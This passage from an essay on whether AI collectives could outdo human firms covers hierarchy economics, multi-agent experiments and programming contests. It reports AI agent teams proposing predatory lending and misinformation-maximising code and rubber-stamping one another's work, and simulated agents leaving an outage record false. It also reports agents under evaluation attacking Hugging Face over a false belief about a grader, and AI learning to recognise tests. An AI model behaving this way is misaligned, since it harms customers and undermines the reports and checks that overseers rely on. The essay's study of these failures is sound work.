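| 117,649 | 2 | 1 | 90% | 99% |

Fewer layers would also mean faster decisions. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* treats the cost of a hierarchy as the sum of its managers' wages and the losses from delay, and AI managers could reduce both.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask when headquarters should own and direct everything instead of leaving assets with local managers. Their model has N local units, such as the cafés in a chain, of which headquarters can process information about K. The number λ is how many times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters coordinates the assets. The number α is the share of the uncoordinated yield that the manager could get without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

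λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of all of them, central ownership is better once coordination makes effort about 1.2 times as productive. If it can keep track of only ten, the condition requires effort to become about twelve times as productive, which is implausible for a café. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might sometimes be better even with a smaller gain. By raising K, AI could make central control worthwhile in many more businesses.

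The formula also assumes that local knowledge can be transferred to headquarters. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is making more of this knowledge transferable by digitising records, learning skills from data on experts at work, and finding patterns that no one working locally had noticed.

Ordinary software has already moved some decisions to the centre. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. These examples show that a centre can acquire a good deal of local knowledge, at least about routine sales, and that human organisations can use such technology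 to reduce their own inefficiencies.

Some local knowledge would remain hard to centralise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare cases with little data, signals that a person has to see or feel, and decisions that cannot wait for a message to travel. For example, a rover on Mars has to avoid rocks by itself, however capable the computer on Earth is.

### Workers with the same goals

Better communication does not help if the speaker has a reason to lie. A department head who wants a larger budget may overstate her costs, so the company pays accountants to check them. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that an AI company could avoid nearly all such costs. If all its workers were AI systems trying to do what the chief executive wants, they could ask one another for information and get honest answers. Dai argues that companies now stop growing when the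 costs of coordination catch up with the benefits of size, so without most of those costs they could become much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

Bostrom similarly argued in his 2014 book that the parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole, so the system might have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. He thought it could also pursue a secret plan for longer than a human organisation could.

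If Dai and Bostrom are right about common goals, the gain in efficiency would be large, because much of what managers, auditors and lawyers do is protect organisations from people whose goals differ from the organisation's. But copying an AI system does not guarantee that the copies will share a goal.

### Copies can still work against each other

Two minds can have goals with the same wording and still conflict. Two princes who each want to be king fight because only one can be. Likewise, if every instance of an AI wants to keep itself running, the instances will compete for computers when there are too few. To have a common goal, they must all want the same outcome, such as the company's survival, whichever instance brings it about.

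Different roles can also bring copies of an AI into conflict. Suppose a company tells one copy to cut purchasing costs and another to protect quality. If each treats its instruction as its final goal, they will clash as human department heads do. But if they treat their roles as ways of helping the company, the purchasing copy will give up a saving that would ruin the product. Dai thinks specialised copies would probably keep the goals of the whole, which is possible, but only if someone designs them to do so.

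Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give reasons to doubt that an AI would avoid the inefficiencies of large organisations by default. An AI system's goals come from its training, its instructions, its users' requests and its accumulated memories, and copies may differ in everything except the training. A cluster of AI systems may therefore have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture.

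Even instances with exactly the same goal can fail to coordinate if they have different information. Two loyal warehouse managers may both send a spare part to the same customer because neither knows what the other has done. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in the discussion below Dai's post. He didn't feel at odds with the aims of the large companies where he had worked, but their plans were too large and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to every worker might not be worth the effort, even if they were all perfectly loyal.

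Dai replied that such a company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses, with a chief executive who steps in only where coordination is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims harm companies considerably more than the problems he had raised. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that even people whose values match perfectly may coordinate poorly. Neither offered measurements, so their discussion doesn't settle how much of a large company's inefficiency shared goals would remove.

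### What one manager can read

A central AI also has to read its subordinates' reports. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the leading models of 2025 could consider between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once. If each of the 117,649 workers wrote one page a day, the daily reports would be about sixty times longer than a model with a 2,000-page limit could consider at once. If the same model managed only 343 subordinates, it could consider almost six pages from each.

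The central AI could have other instances summarise the reports, but then it would depend on their choice of what to leave out, much as Pichai does. It could search the full reports instead, as long as it knew what to look for. Larger context windows would let it consider more at once, but the same progress might let each worker do more in a day, giving its manager more to read. If a manager and its subordinates all work a hundred times faster than people, the manager has no more time to review each subordinate's work than a human manager would.

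Genewein and colleagues expect that as a collective with a fixed amount of computing power grows, coordination and communication will use more of that power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite recent studies in which teams of AI agents often did no better than a single agent. Even if each message took very little computing power, having 6.9 billion pairs of AI instances exchange messages would waste a great deal of it.

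### Shared mistakes and the cost of checking

Even loyal workers make mistakes, so someone still has to check their work. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. If a second reviewer misses errors independently of the first, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy with the same blind spots and the same information, it misses the same errors as the first, and adding more copies would not help.

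People make different mistakes, so a company may notice when one branch does worse than the others. If every branch used the same AI model, a mistake in the model could appear in all of them at once, leaving no better branch for comparison. An enemy could also exploit these shared flaws. Bostrom's AI has no disgruntled employee to bribe, but a false message that persuades one instance may persuade all of them. Genewein and colleagues list defence against such cascades of persuasion as an open problem.

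AI workers might be easier to check than people. An operator can record everything an instance does and restore a saved copy to see how it behaves in a different situation. If the instances couldn't tell a test from real work, they would resemble Calvo and Wellisz's workers, who never know when a supervisor is looking. That would be a big advantage over human firms, although a very capable AI system might learn to recognise tests.

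Arbel and colleagues think AI managers would have good reason to check on their subordinates, because a manager that delegates power to an AI with different goals could lose its resources. They imagine these managers running audits, watching their subordinates and testing new instances before trusting them. Monitoring in a human company involves much the same work. Monitoring is particularly hard when people can't judge the work being done. Genewein and colleagues treat the lack of fast, reliable ways to evaluate superhuman abilities as a possible obstacle to building superintelligence.

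### Can a company outgrow the market?

Dai's idea that copies of one AI might run the whole economy also raises the problem of what limits a company's size. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies exist when people could trade with one another instead. Williamson (1988) recounts his explanation in *The Logic of Economic Organization*. A company is useful when it can organise an activity at less cost than the market can, and it reaches its limit when organising one more transaction inside costs more than buying from outside. If AI reduces the cost of internal coordination, companies should grow.

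But companies also rely on information from the markets around them. A car maker that buys steel doesn't have to find out how much railways and shipbuilders need it, because their demand has already affected the price. If one AI collective owned the steelworks and all their customers, steel would have no market price. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that central planners cannot use resources efficiently because they lack such prices. When mines, machines and factories have no private owners, nobody trades them, so no market sets their prices.

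Dai suggests that divisions of an AI company could charge one another efficient prices, equal to what it costs to make one more unit. Honest copies of the AI would report their costs truthfully, which human managers often don't. But they can only report what they know. If there is a cheaper way to make steel that nobody has tried, every division can honestly report the wrong cost. In a market, a rival might try the cheaper method and take its competitors' customers.

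Shah raised a related worry about divisions that no longer compete with outside firms. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, so the company could close one that lost money. Shah accepted this but pointed out that it might not work if each division had become a monopoly. For example, the company could not simply close its only steelworks, and it would have no competitor's steelworks to compare it with.

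Customers would not share the collective's goals either. Dai himself explains that buyers have a reason to hide how much they would pay, since a monopolist would use that information to charge them more. People can still show what they prefer by choosing between sellers, but not if there is only one.

For these reasons, Patel does not think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, he argues that planning inside a company may work better than a market in the short run, but that it needs an outside test of success, which profits and losses provide. An AI company as large as today's Google would still face that test. If its efficiency let it grow until it had absorbed its suppliers and competitors, it would lose the test and could eventually lack the information it needs to tell whether its plans are working.

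A large AI collective could set up internal markets. Genewein and colleagues describe economies of AI agents that coordinate through auctions and prices. Such markets might recover some of the missing information, but agents that respond to local incentives may again have reasons to bargain, hide what they know and pursue their own gain. Dai also admits that intellectuals once had theoretical reasons to expect central planning to outperform markets, and he calls this a cautionary tale for arguments like his own.

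### Which losses would remain?

A collective of AI instances would avoid only a few of the inefficiencies of human organisations. If it could copy trained instances, it would not have to train each worker from scratch or lose a worker's knowledge when that worker left. If its instances shared a common goal, it would also avoid bribery, padded budgets and struggles over promotion.

Control loss would probably shrink, because instances could pass on instructions more accurately and each manager could supervise more of them. Each message would take less time and effort, and headquarters could use more local knowledge. None of these problems would disappear, because managers would still have limited attention and some knowledge would still arrive too late. A human company with good AI tools could also reduce them, though its staff would still communicate slowly and have their own aims.

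Other inefficiencies would return in a different form. Managers would watch for mistakes and for instances whose goals had drifted, instead of for laziness. There might be fewer errors that every instance makes at once, rather than many small, varied ones. Agency cost would return at the top, between the AI collective and its owners. Patel thinks this would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while its shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now.

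By Williamson's formula, if the AI at the top carries out 90 per cent of what its owners want, and each of the six handovers below it preserves 99 per cent of what it receives, about 85 per cent of the owners' intention reaches the workers. If the AI at the top carries out only half of what the owners want, at most half can reach the workers, however faithful the copies below it are.

A human organisation has some protection in that case, because its staff can refuse an order, delay it or quietly correct it. Arbital notes that even tobacco companies are made up of people who might balk at a plan to destroy humanity. Williamson's model counts such refusals as control loss, so a perfectly obedient AI collective, which has no control loss, would lack this protection.

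## What have tests of AI agents and AI teams shown so far?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works through a task step by step and can use tools such as email or a web browser. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, have seen some agents in a team refuse to help with a client's harmful request, as human staff might. The other agents stopped emailing them and finished the job without them.

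The refusals came up in an experiment that compared single AI agents with small teams of agents. Such experiments measure whether AI systems gain or lose by working in groups. Contests between AI systems and people instead measure how well an AI system solves problems compared with the best humans.

### Anthropic's AI consultancy

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model, using 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a plan for a client who wanted more profit or lower costs. The researchers based each of these tasks on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In the other two, the agents wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to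 treat for sepsis.

In all the tasks, business success conflicted with ethics. In the news task, false articles attracted more views on average, so a program that maximised views would spread misinformation. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

A consultancy team had managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing its plan. A software team had a project manager, who split up the work, and coders, who approved one another's code. Each consultancy task ran 15 times and each software task 50 times. The researchers also tried 90 designs for the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in a hierarchy, around a central hub, in a flat group or at random, but the design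 made little difference.

The researchers scored the software by running it on new data. For the consultancy, a language model graded each plan on its business value and how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 ethics scale, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earns full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

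A language model might simply have rewarded cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the teams' plans an average of 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72, a somewhat smaller gap than the model's 0.42 and 0.85. The human raters were paid online workers, not specialists in ethics.

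In a blog post about the experiment, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wants more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics.

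The teams lost ethical limits in much the same way that Williamson's firm loses its chief executive's intentions. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not consider what the whole plan would do. If a manager left a limit out of a sub-task, the agent given that sub-task tended to ignore the limit. Checking did not reliably catch these failures. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

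Wei Dai's argument for very large AI companies assumes that AI workers will all try to do what the chief executive wants. Every agent in these teams ran on the same model, but they still did not all weigh the same considerations. An agent's role also affected what it paid attention to.

### Were the teams more capable or just more willing?

A team might score higher on business because it finds better plans, or because it proposes plans that a single agent would reject. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

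| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

When the model was changed, nearly all of the teams' business advantage in the consultancy and sepsis tasks disappeared, along with their ethical shortfall. If teams had been much better at finding good plans, some of that advantage should have remained. The Opus 4.1 teams therefore seem to have done better mostly because they were willing to do things that a single agent wasn't. In the news task, both the advantage and the shortfall stayed about the same.

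There is some evidence that teams also searched more widely. In the sepsis task, 24 of the 50 programs by single agents just asked a language model for a decision without showing it any examples, while the teams tried more varied methods. But Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which an agent can raise one of two scores by sacrificing some of the other, so the results cannot show how much a team would gain on ordinary work, where doing the job well harms nobody.

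The result depends on the model, so the words "can be" in the paper's current title are also important. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low on ethics. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were much more effective than teams, because agents in the teams often failed to send emails in the right format. A high business score for a consultancy plan means only that a grader thought it practical, original and likely to save money.

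### When does a team help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks without this built-in conflict. The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The teams worked in four ways. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task as equals. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The members of each team shared the same total number of steps that a single agent had.

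| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team, relative change | Worst type of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

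The financial tasks are easy to split among several agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. A single agent has to do this work in sequence and tends to run out of steps before it has looked at any part closely.

The Minecraft tasks are serial. An agent makes a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The centralised teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the materials. They used much of their budget on messages about the task.

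Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, working in a team changed performance by −0.3 per cent, because the process losses roughly cancelled the gains. However, operators can choose a different arrangement for each task. They could use a team for the financial analysis and a single agent for the wall. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases that had not been used to build it, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A human company can also give a job to one person, but it still has to pay its other employees. Being able to change the size of the workforce for each task may be a larger advantage for AI collectives than anything their members gain from working together.

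Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this holds, teams would become less useful for any given job as models improve, though people would probably give the better models harder jobs. Six sets of tasks are weak evidence for such a threshold. Office work was an exception, since single agents solved 63 per cent of the tasks and the best type of team still did slightly better. The tests of fixing software and using the command line had only 20 tasks each, so chance could explain the smaller differences in the table.

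In the study, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams. These numbers are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how often the teams failed. On whole tasks, the teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The study tests whether splitting a fixed budget of steps among several agents helps. A developer could instead give each new agent a full budget of its own, as a company does when it hires someone. That would cost more, and teams already used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to match its performance. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

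### How teams of agents go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied why teams of AI agents fail, using 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks for building such teams. The teams failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks, depending on the framework. The researchers sorted the causes into 14 types in three groups: poor instructions or a poor division of work, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

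These tests used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the failure rates are weak evidence of what teams can do now. But the same types of failure have persisted with newer models. In Shen's experiment, reviewers running on Claude Opus 4.1 often just ran the existing tests and approved the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

An informal simulation shows how such failures can build up over a longer job. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an imaginary company, Helios Field Services, with five AI employees in charge of operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. An important customer suffers an outage, and a clock in the billing system tracks how long it lasts. If it goes beyond an agreed time, the company owes the customer a credit.

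The finance agent wrote a note that mentioned the timing of a release but not the decision to withhold an approval, which had helped cause the delay. The engineering agent relied on that note and dropped the decision altogether, and the operations agent then relied on the engineering note. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the record. The billing system ended up with the clock stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough for the customer to get the credit. A single agent that went through the same events kept the record accurate.

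Each agent in this chain relied on another agent's summary, which left something out for understandable reasons. So the losses Williamson described on the way down a hierarchy can also occur between equals.

But the simulation is weak evidence about how often teams fail this way, because its designer tried several scenarios before finding one in which the team failed. The team got the record right when all the agents could see one lasting document. Human companies also keep shared records, and an AI collective could easily keep much more complete ones. The remaining difficulty would be getting every agent to go back and read them after it has formed a view.

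### Does adding more agents help?

Most of these teams had fewer than 20 members, so they provide little evidence about AI collectives the size of a company. A few researchers have systematically varied the number of agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested groups of 1 to 32 agents on building web applications such as an online shop or a library catalogue. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

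Wu and colleagues treat eight agents as the most efficient team size, judging by tokens per agent. That is an odd measure of efficiency, because it can fall simply because each agent does less. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, and someone who wants a working online shop cares about the total cost, the quality and the waiting time. The result does suggest that coordination takes up more of each agent's effort in a large team, as Genewein and colleagues expected.

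Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, measured accuracy instead. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the agents exchange messages to work out which country it belongs to. In the main version, they talk in pairs. Accuracy rose with team size up to 16 agents and then fell. Shaw reports that the teams ranged from 4 to 128 agents in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article for NTT Research, where Pavlova and Tanaka work.

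In one example, the flag was French. Four agents did not have enough evidence between them to identify it. Sixteen agents agreed on France, while sixty-four split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white stripes. A larger group contains more agents who have seen a blue stripe, but also more who have seen only red and white and who reassure one another that the flag is Peruvian. Large groups were therefore less likely than small ones to agree on a wrong answer, but more likely to reach no agreement.

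The game's design may explain part of the decline, because each agent remembers only the last eight messages it received. Those messages can come from at most about half of the other members in a group of 16, and 6 per cent in a group of 128.

Changing how the agents worked together made a large difference. In a version where every agent saw all the others' current answers, better instructions on how to use those answers raised the share of correct final answers from 54 to 81 per cent. In another version, a manager agent that saw none of the flag decided from the others' reports. The team was right 57 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4 as the manager and about 48 per cent with the older GPT-4o.

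Teams of eight that mixed the two models did better than teams with only one model. The two models were about equally accurate when they guessed alone, but they made different mistakes. An AI collective that runs on copies of a single model gives up this advantage of varied workers.

Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results directly to the groups of agents that companies use. They observed the decline after 16 in one artificial game, and a different memory limit or set of messages might move the peak. They also cite earlier work in which agents voted without talking, and accuracy kept improving as more agents were added. The problem in the flag game therefore comes from how the agents influence one another, and a better procedure might remove much of it.

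### What a large group ends up wanting

Group size can also change what a group of agents prefers. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple game about agreeing on a word. Agents are repeatedly paired at random, and each chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. No agent has a reason to prefer either word, and eventually the whole group usually settles on one.

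The researchers tested four language models. To study very large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible set of five meetings, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, where two of the researchers work.

A group's choice often differed from what its members preferred at the start. Some groups strengthened a slight preference until they chose the same word every time. Others developed a strong preference although their members had none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable. For a given model and set of words, all groups above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents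 to about ten thousand.

This game is relevant to whether copies of an AI would keep a common goal. It does not measure how well large groups work, because the players were only trying to match a partner. A developer who had tested one copy, or five, might not be able to predict what ten thousand would settle on. Human groups adopt odd conventions too, but a company's staff are less alike than copies of one model and usually know that they belong to a company.

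More capable AI agents can do worse as a group when they compete for a resource. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a game in which agents decide whether to use a limited resource or hold back. Whether more sophisticated agents do better as a group depends on how much of the resource is available per agent. The paper cites an earlier test by Mori and colleagues in which larger and more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse together than smaller ones. These agents had no common goal, so they resemble rival firms more than colleagues. But instances of one AI could be in the same position if they had to compete for computing power.

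Hundreds of AI agents can also coordinate without a manager on a project nobody asked them to do, and can share a mistaken belief about why it is worth doing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Pavlova and Tanaka, a few agents had formed a false belief about how an automated grader would judge their work, and the belief spread to others through their messages. A few agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did.

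### Contests against people

Programming contests compare AI systems with people rather than with each other, under rules written for people. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems of the 2025 world finals, which would have put it ahead of every team. The system combined several general reasoning models, and GPT-5 alone solved eleven.

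In the algorithm division of the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest, OpenAI's system competed against individual humans. Contestants in this division look for efficient ways to compute exact answers to difficult mathematical problems. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. After two hours it had still not solved two of the problems, and it needed about three hours for one of them. OpenAI sponsored the event. One of its researchers said that six months earlier its systems could not have solved most of these problems.

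Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that two of the five problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists. As a rough comparison with the whole group, a team that combined all the finalists' individual results would have solved three problems and still lost to the AI.

A real team of twelve might have done better than that. The finalists often worked on the same problems, whereas teammates could have divided them up, given their strongest members all seven hours for the hardest two, and helped one another. Still, the result suggests that an AI system can now beat a dozen of the world's best people at a task where each problem needs one good idea and extra people help only a little.

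The margin was smaller at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. Two Chinese companies reported full marks at that year's mathematical olympiad, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026), but contestants in both competitions work alone.

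Ginsburg's results also show how much an AI system can gain by working like a crowd. On the 2025 olympiad problems, extra training raised a small Nemotron model's score from 130 points to 291. When the same model could write many different solutions, evaluate them and improve them, it reached 468, above the gold medal threshold. This process added slightly more points than the training did. It works particularly well in programming, because running a program quickly shows whether it fails.

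These contests limit time, but they don't make the two sides equal in other ways. The AI system can write and test hundreds of programs in an afternoon, which no student can do. That is a real advantage if the goal is to solve the problem, but it makes the contests a poor measure of how clever the model is on each attempt.

### Longer and more open-ended work

Contests in AtCoder's heuristic division are a little closer to what companies do, because the problems have no perfect answer and contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model after ten hours. In 2026 the organisers chose a problem they expected to suit humans, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

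If he is right, the AI's advantage in that contest was partly speed. People might have written an equally good program in a week, but they could not have done so in two days.

Even this contest is narrow compared with the work of an organisation. Contestants receive a complete statement of the problem, and the organisers score every program by the same rule. A company entering a new market has to find out what the problem is, persuade customers and suppliers to cooperate, and wait months to see whether it chose well. The agents at Helios Field Services had trouble keeping an accurate account of a single outage over a few rounds of messages, even though they had no competitors.

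None of these experiments and contests set an AI system against a whole organisation with the same open-ended goal. The human side was at most a team of three students or a set of individual champions. Shen's AI consultancy did the sort of work firms do, but it competed only with single AI agents.

A fair test might give the same client's problem to an AI collective and to a real consultancy, with the same money, deadline and access to the client's staff. The consultancy should be free to use AI tools, since its competitors would be. The researchers would then need to have both plans carried out, perhaps in different branches of one company, and compare the profits a year later. They would need to repeat this with many clients, because luck affects any one business. They would also need to decide beforehand how to count a plan that earns more by breaking the law, because Shen's results suggest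 that an AI team could win that way.

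## Would an AI be more creative than an organisation?

Most creative work has three parts: producing varied ideas, recognising the good ones and carrying them out. At a drug company, chemists propose compounds, managers choose which ones to fund, and laboratories try to turn those into medicines that work. Finding the best idea is harder for the company than for the organisers of a programming contest, who can run every program. An AI system could be better than an organisation at one of these parts and worse at another.

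### Do large teams have fewer new ideas?

Many people suspect that large groups are unoriginal, and the best-known evidence comes from science. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field with new ideas while large teams tend to develop existing ones.

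They used a measure called the disruption index. It rests on the idea that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the work it drew on. For any given paper, the index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. A score of 1 means that the paper has completely eclipsed its predecessors. A score of −1 means that later authors always cite it together with them.

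*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the study, found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Papers by single authors were as likely as those by teams of five to be among the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes, so people's choice of teams does not explain all of it.

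However, the index also depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose 100 later papers cite a study, 60 of them without citing any of its references and 40 along with at least one, while 300 others cite only its references. The study scores (60 − 40)/400, or 0.05. If the same study had listed twenty more references, more of the 100 papers, perhaps 55, would also happen to cite one of its references, and perhaps 900 other papers would cite only the references. The score would then be (45 − 55)/1,000, or −0.01.

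Large teams do list more references. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) adjusted for this in 7.8 million articles and found that team size made very little difference, and that disruption rose with team size once a paper had eight or more authors. They also objected to Wu and colleagues' use of percentiles, because most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others.

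Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were about as long as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also devised a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Prize-winning and other celebrated papers scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper at least 94 per cent of the time on the new index, compared with 26 to 79 per cent on the old one, depending on the prize or list.

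Wu and two co-authors replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). Their example is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another team had just done the same with rubidium, so the paper extended an existing discovery. The old index gives it −0.55, which seems right, and the new one gives it +0.61. The new index has this problem because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never lower the paper's score below zero. A famous paper therefore scores well against most of its references, whether it built on them or replaced them. Since large teams' papers also get more citations on average, the new index may partly measure how much attention a paper gets.

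Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, those by teams were still more likely than those by single authors to be in the 5 per cent that most strongly develop existing work. This doesn't show that teams write fewer disruptive papers, because they could write more of both kinds. The two sides disagree even about whether the old index depends on reference lists, so we can't currently tell from citation data whether large teams are less original.

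A company with 100,000 staff can have thousands of small teams and put a large one behind whichever idea succeeds. But the way it chooses among those small teams may be a problem. In their 2017 version, Wu and colleagues found that among papers acknowledging money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that reviewers may be cautious, applicants may write what cautious reviewers want, or teams may feel bound by the plans they promised to follow. If so, an organisation could make its small teams less original by requiring them to apply for permission.

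### What can a thousand copies add?

An AI collective can have as many members as its computers can run, but every copy of a model has had the same training. When two copies get the same question and information, their answers differ only by chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. So the copies may express the same idea in different words.

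The earlier model of choosing the best of many ideas shows how large this disadvantage could be. As before, the standard deviation is 20, and r is the correlation between different proposers' scores. The table compares groups of 1,000. The last column assumes that the people or systems choosing the idea are poor judges, who get only half of the possible gain from having many ideas.

| 1,000 proposers | Average idea | r | Best idea, perfect judges | Chosen idea, poor judges |
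|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with independent ideas | 100 | 0 | 165 | 132 |
| People who think partly alike | 100 | 0.5 | 146 | 123 |
| AI copies, no better on average | 100 | 0.9 | 120 | 110 |
| AI copies, better on average | 130 | 0.9 | 150 | 140 |
| AI copies, much better on average | 150 | 0.9 | 170 | 160 |

If r is 0.9 and the copies are no better than people on average, a thousand of them would reach only about 120. Four people with independent ideas would do as well. A million copies would reach only about 131.

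Copies of an AI can be very similar and still beat a group of people if their average is high enough. Copies with an average of 150 beat a thousand independent people, although each copy adds little to the others. An average of about 125 would be enough to beat a more realistic group, whose members think partly alike.

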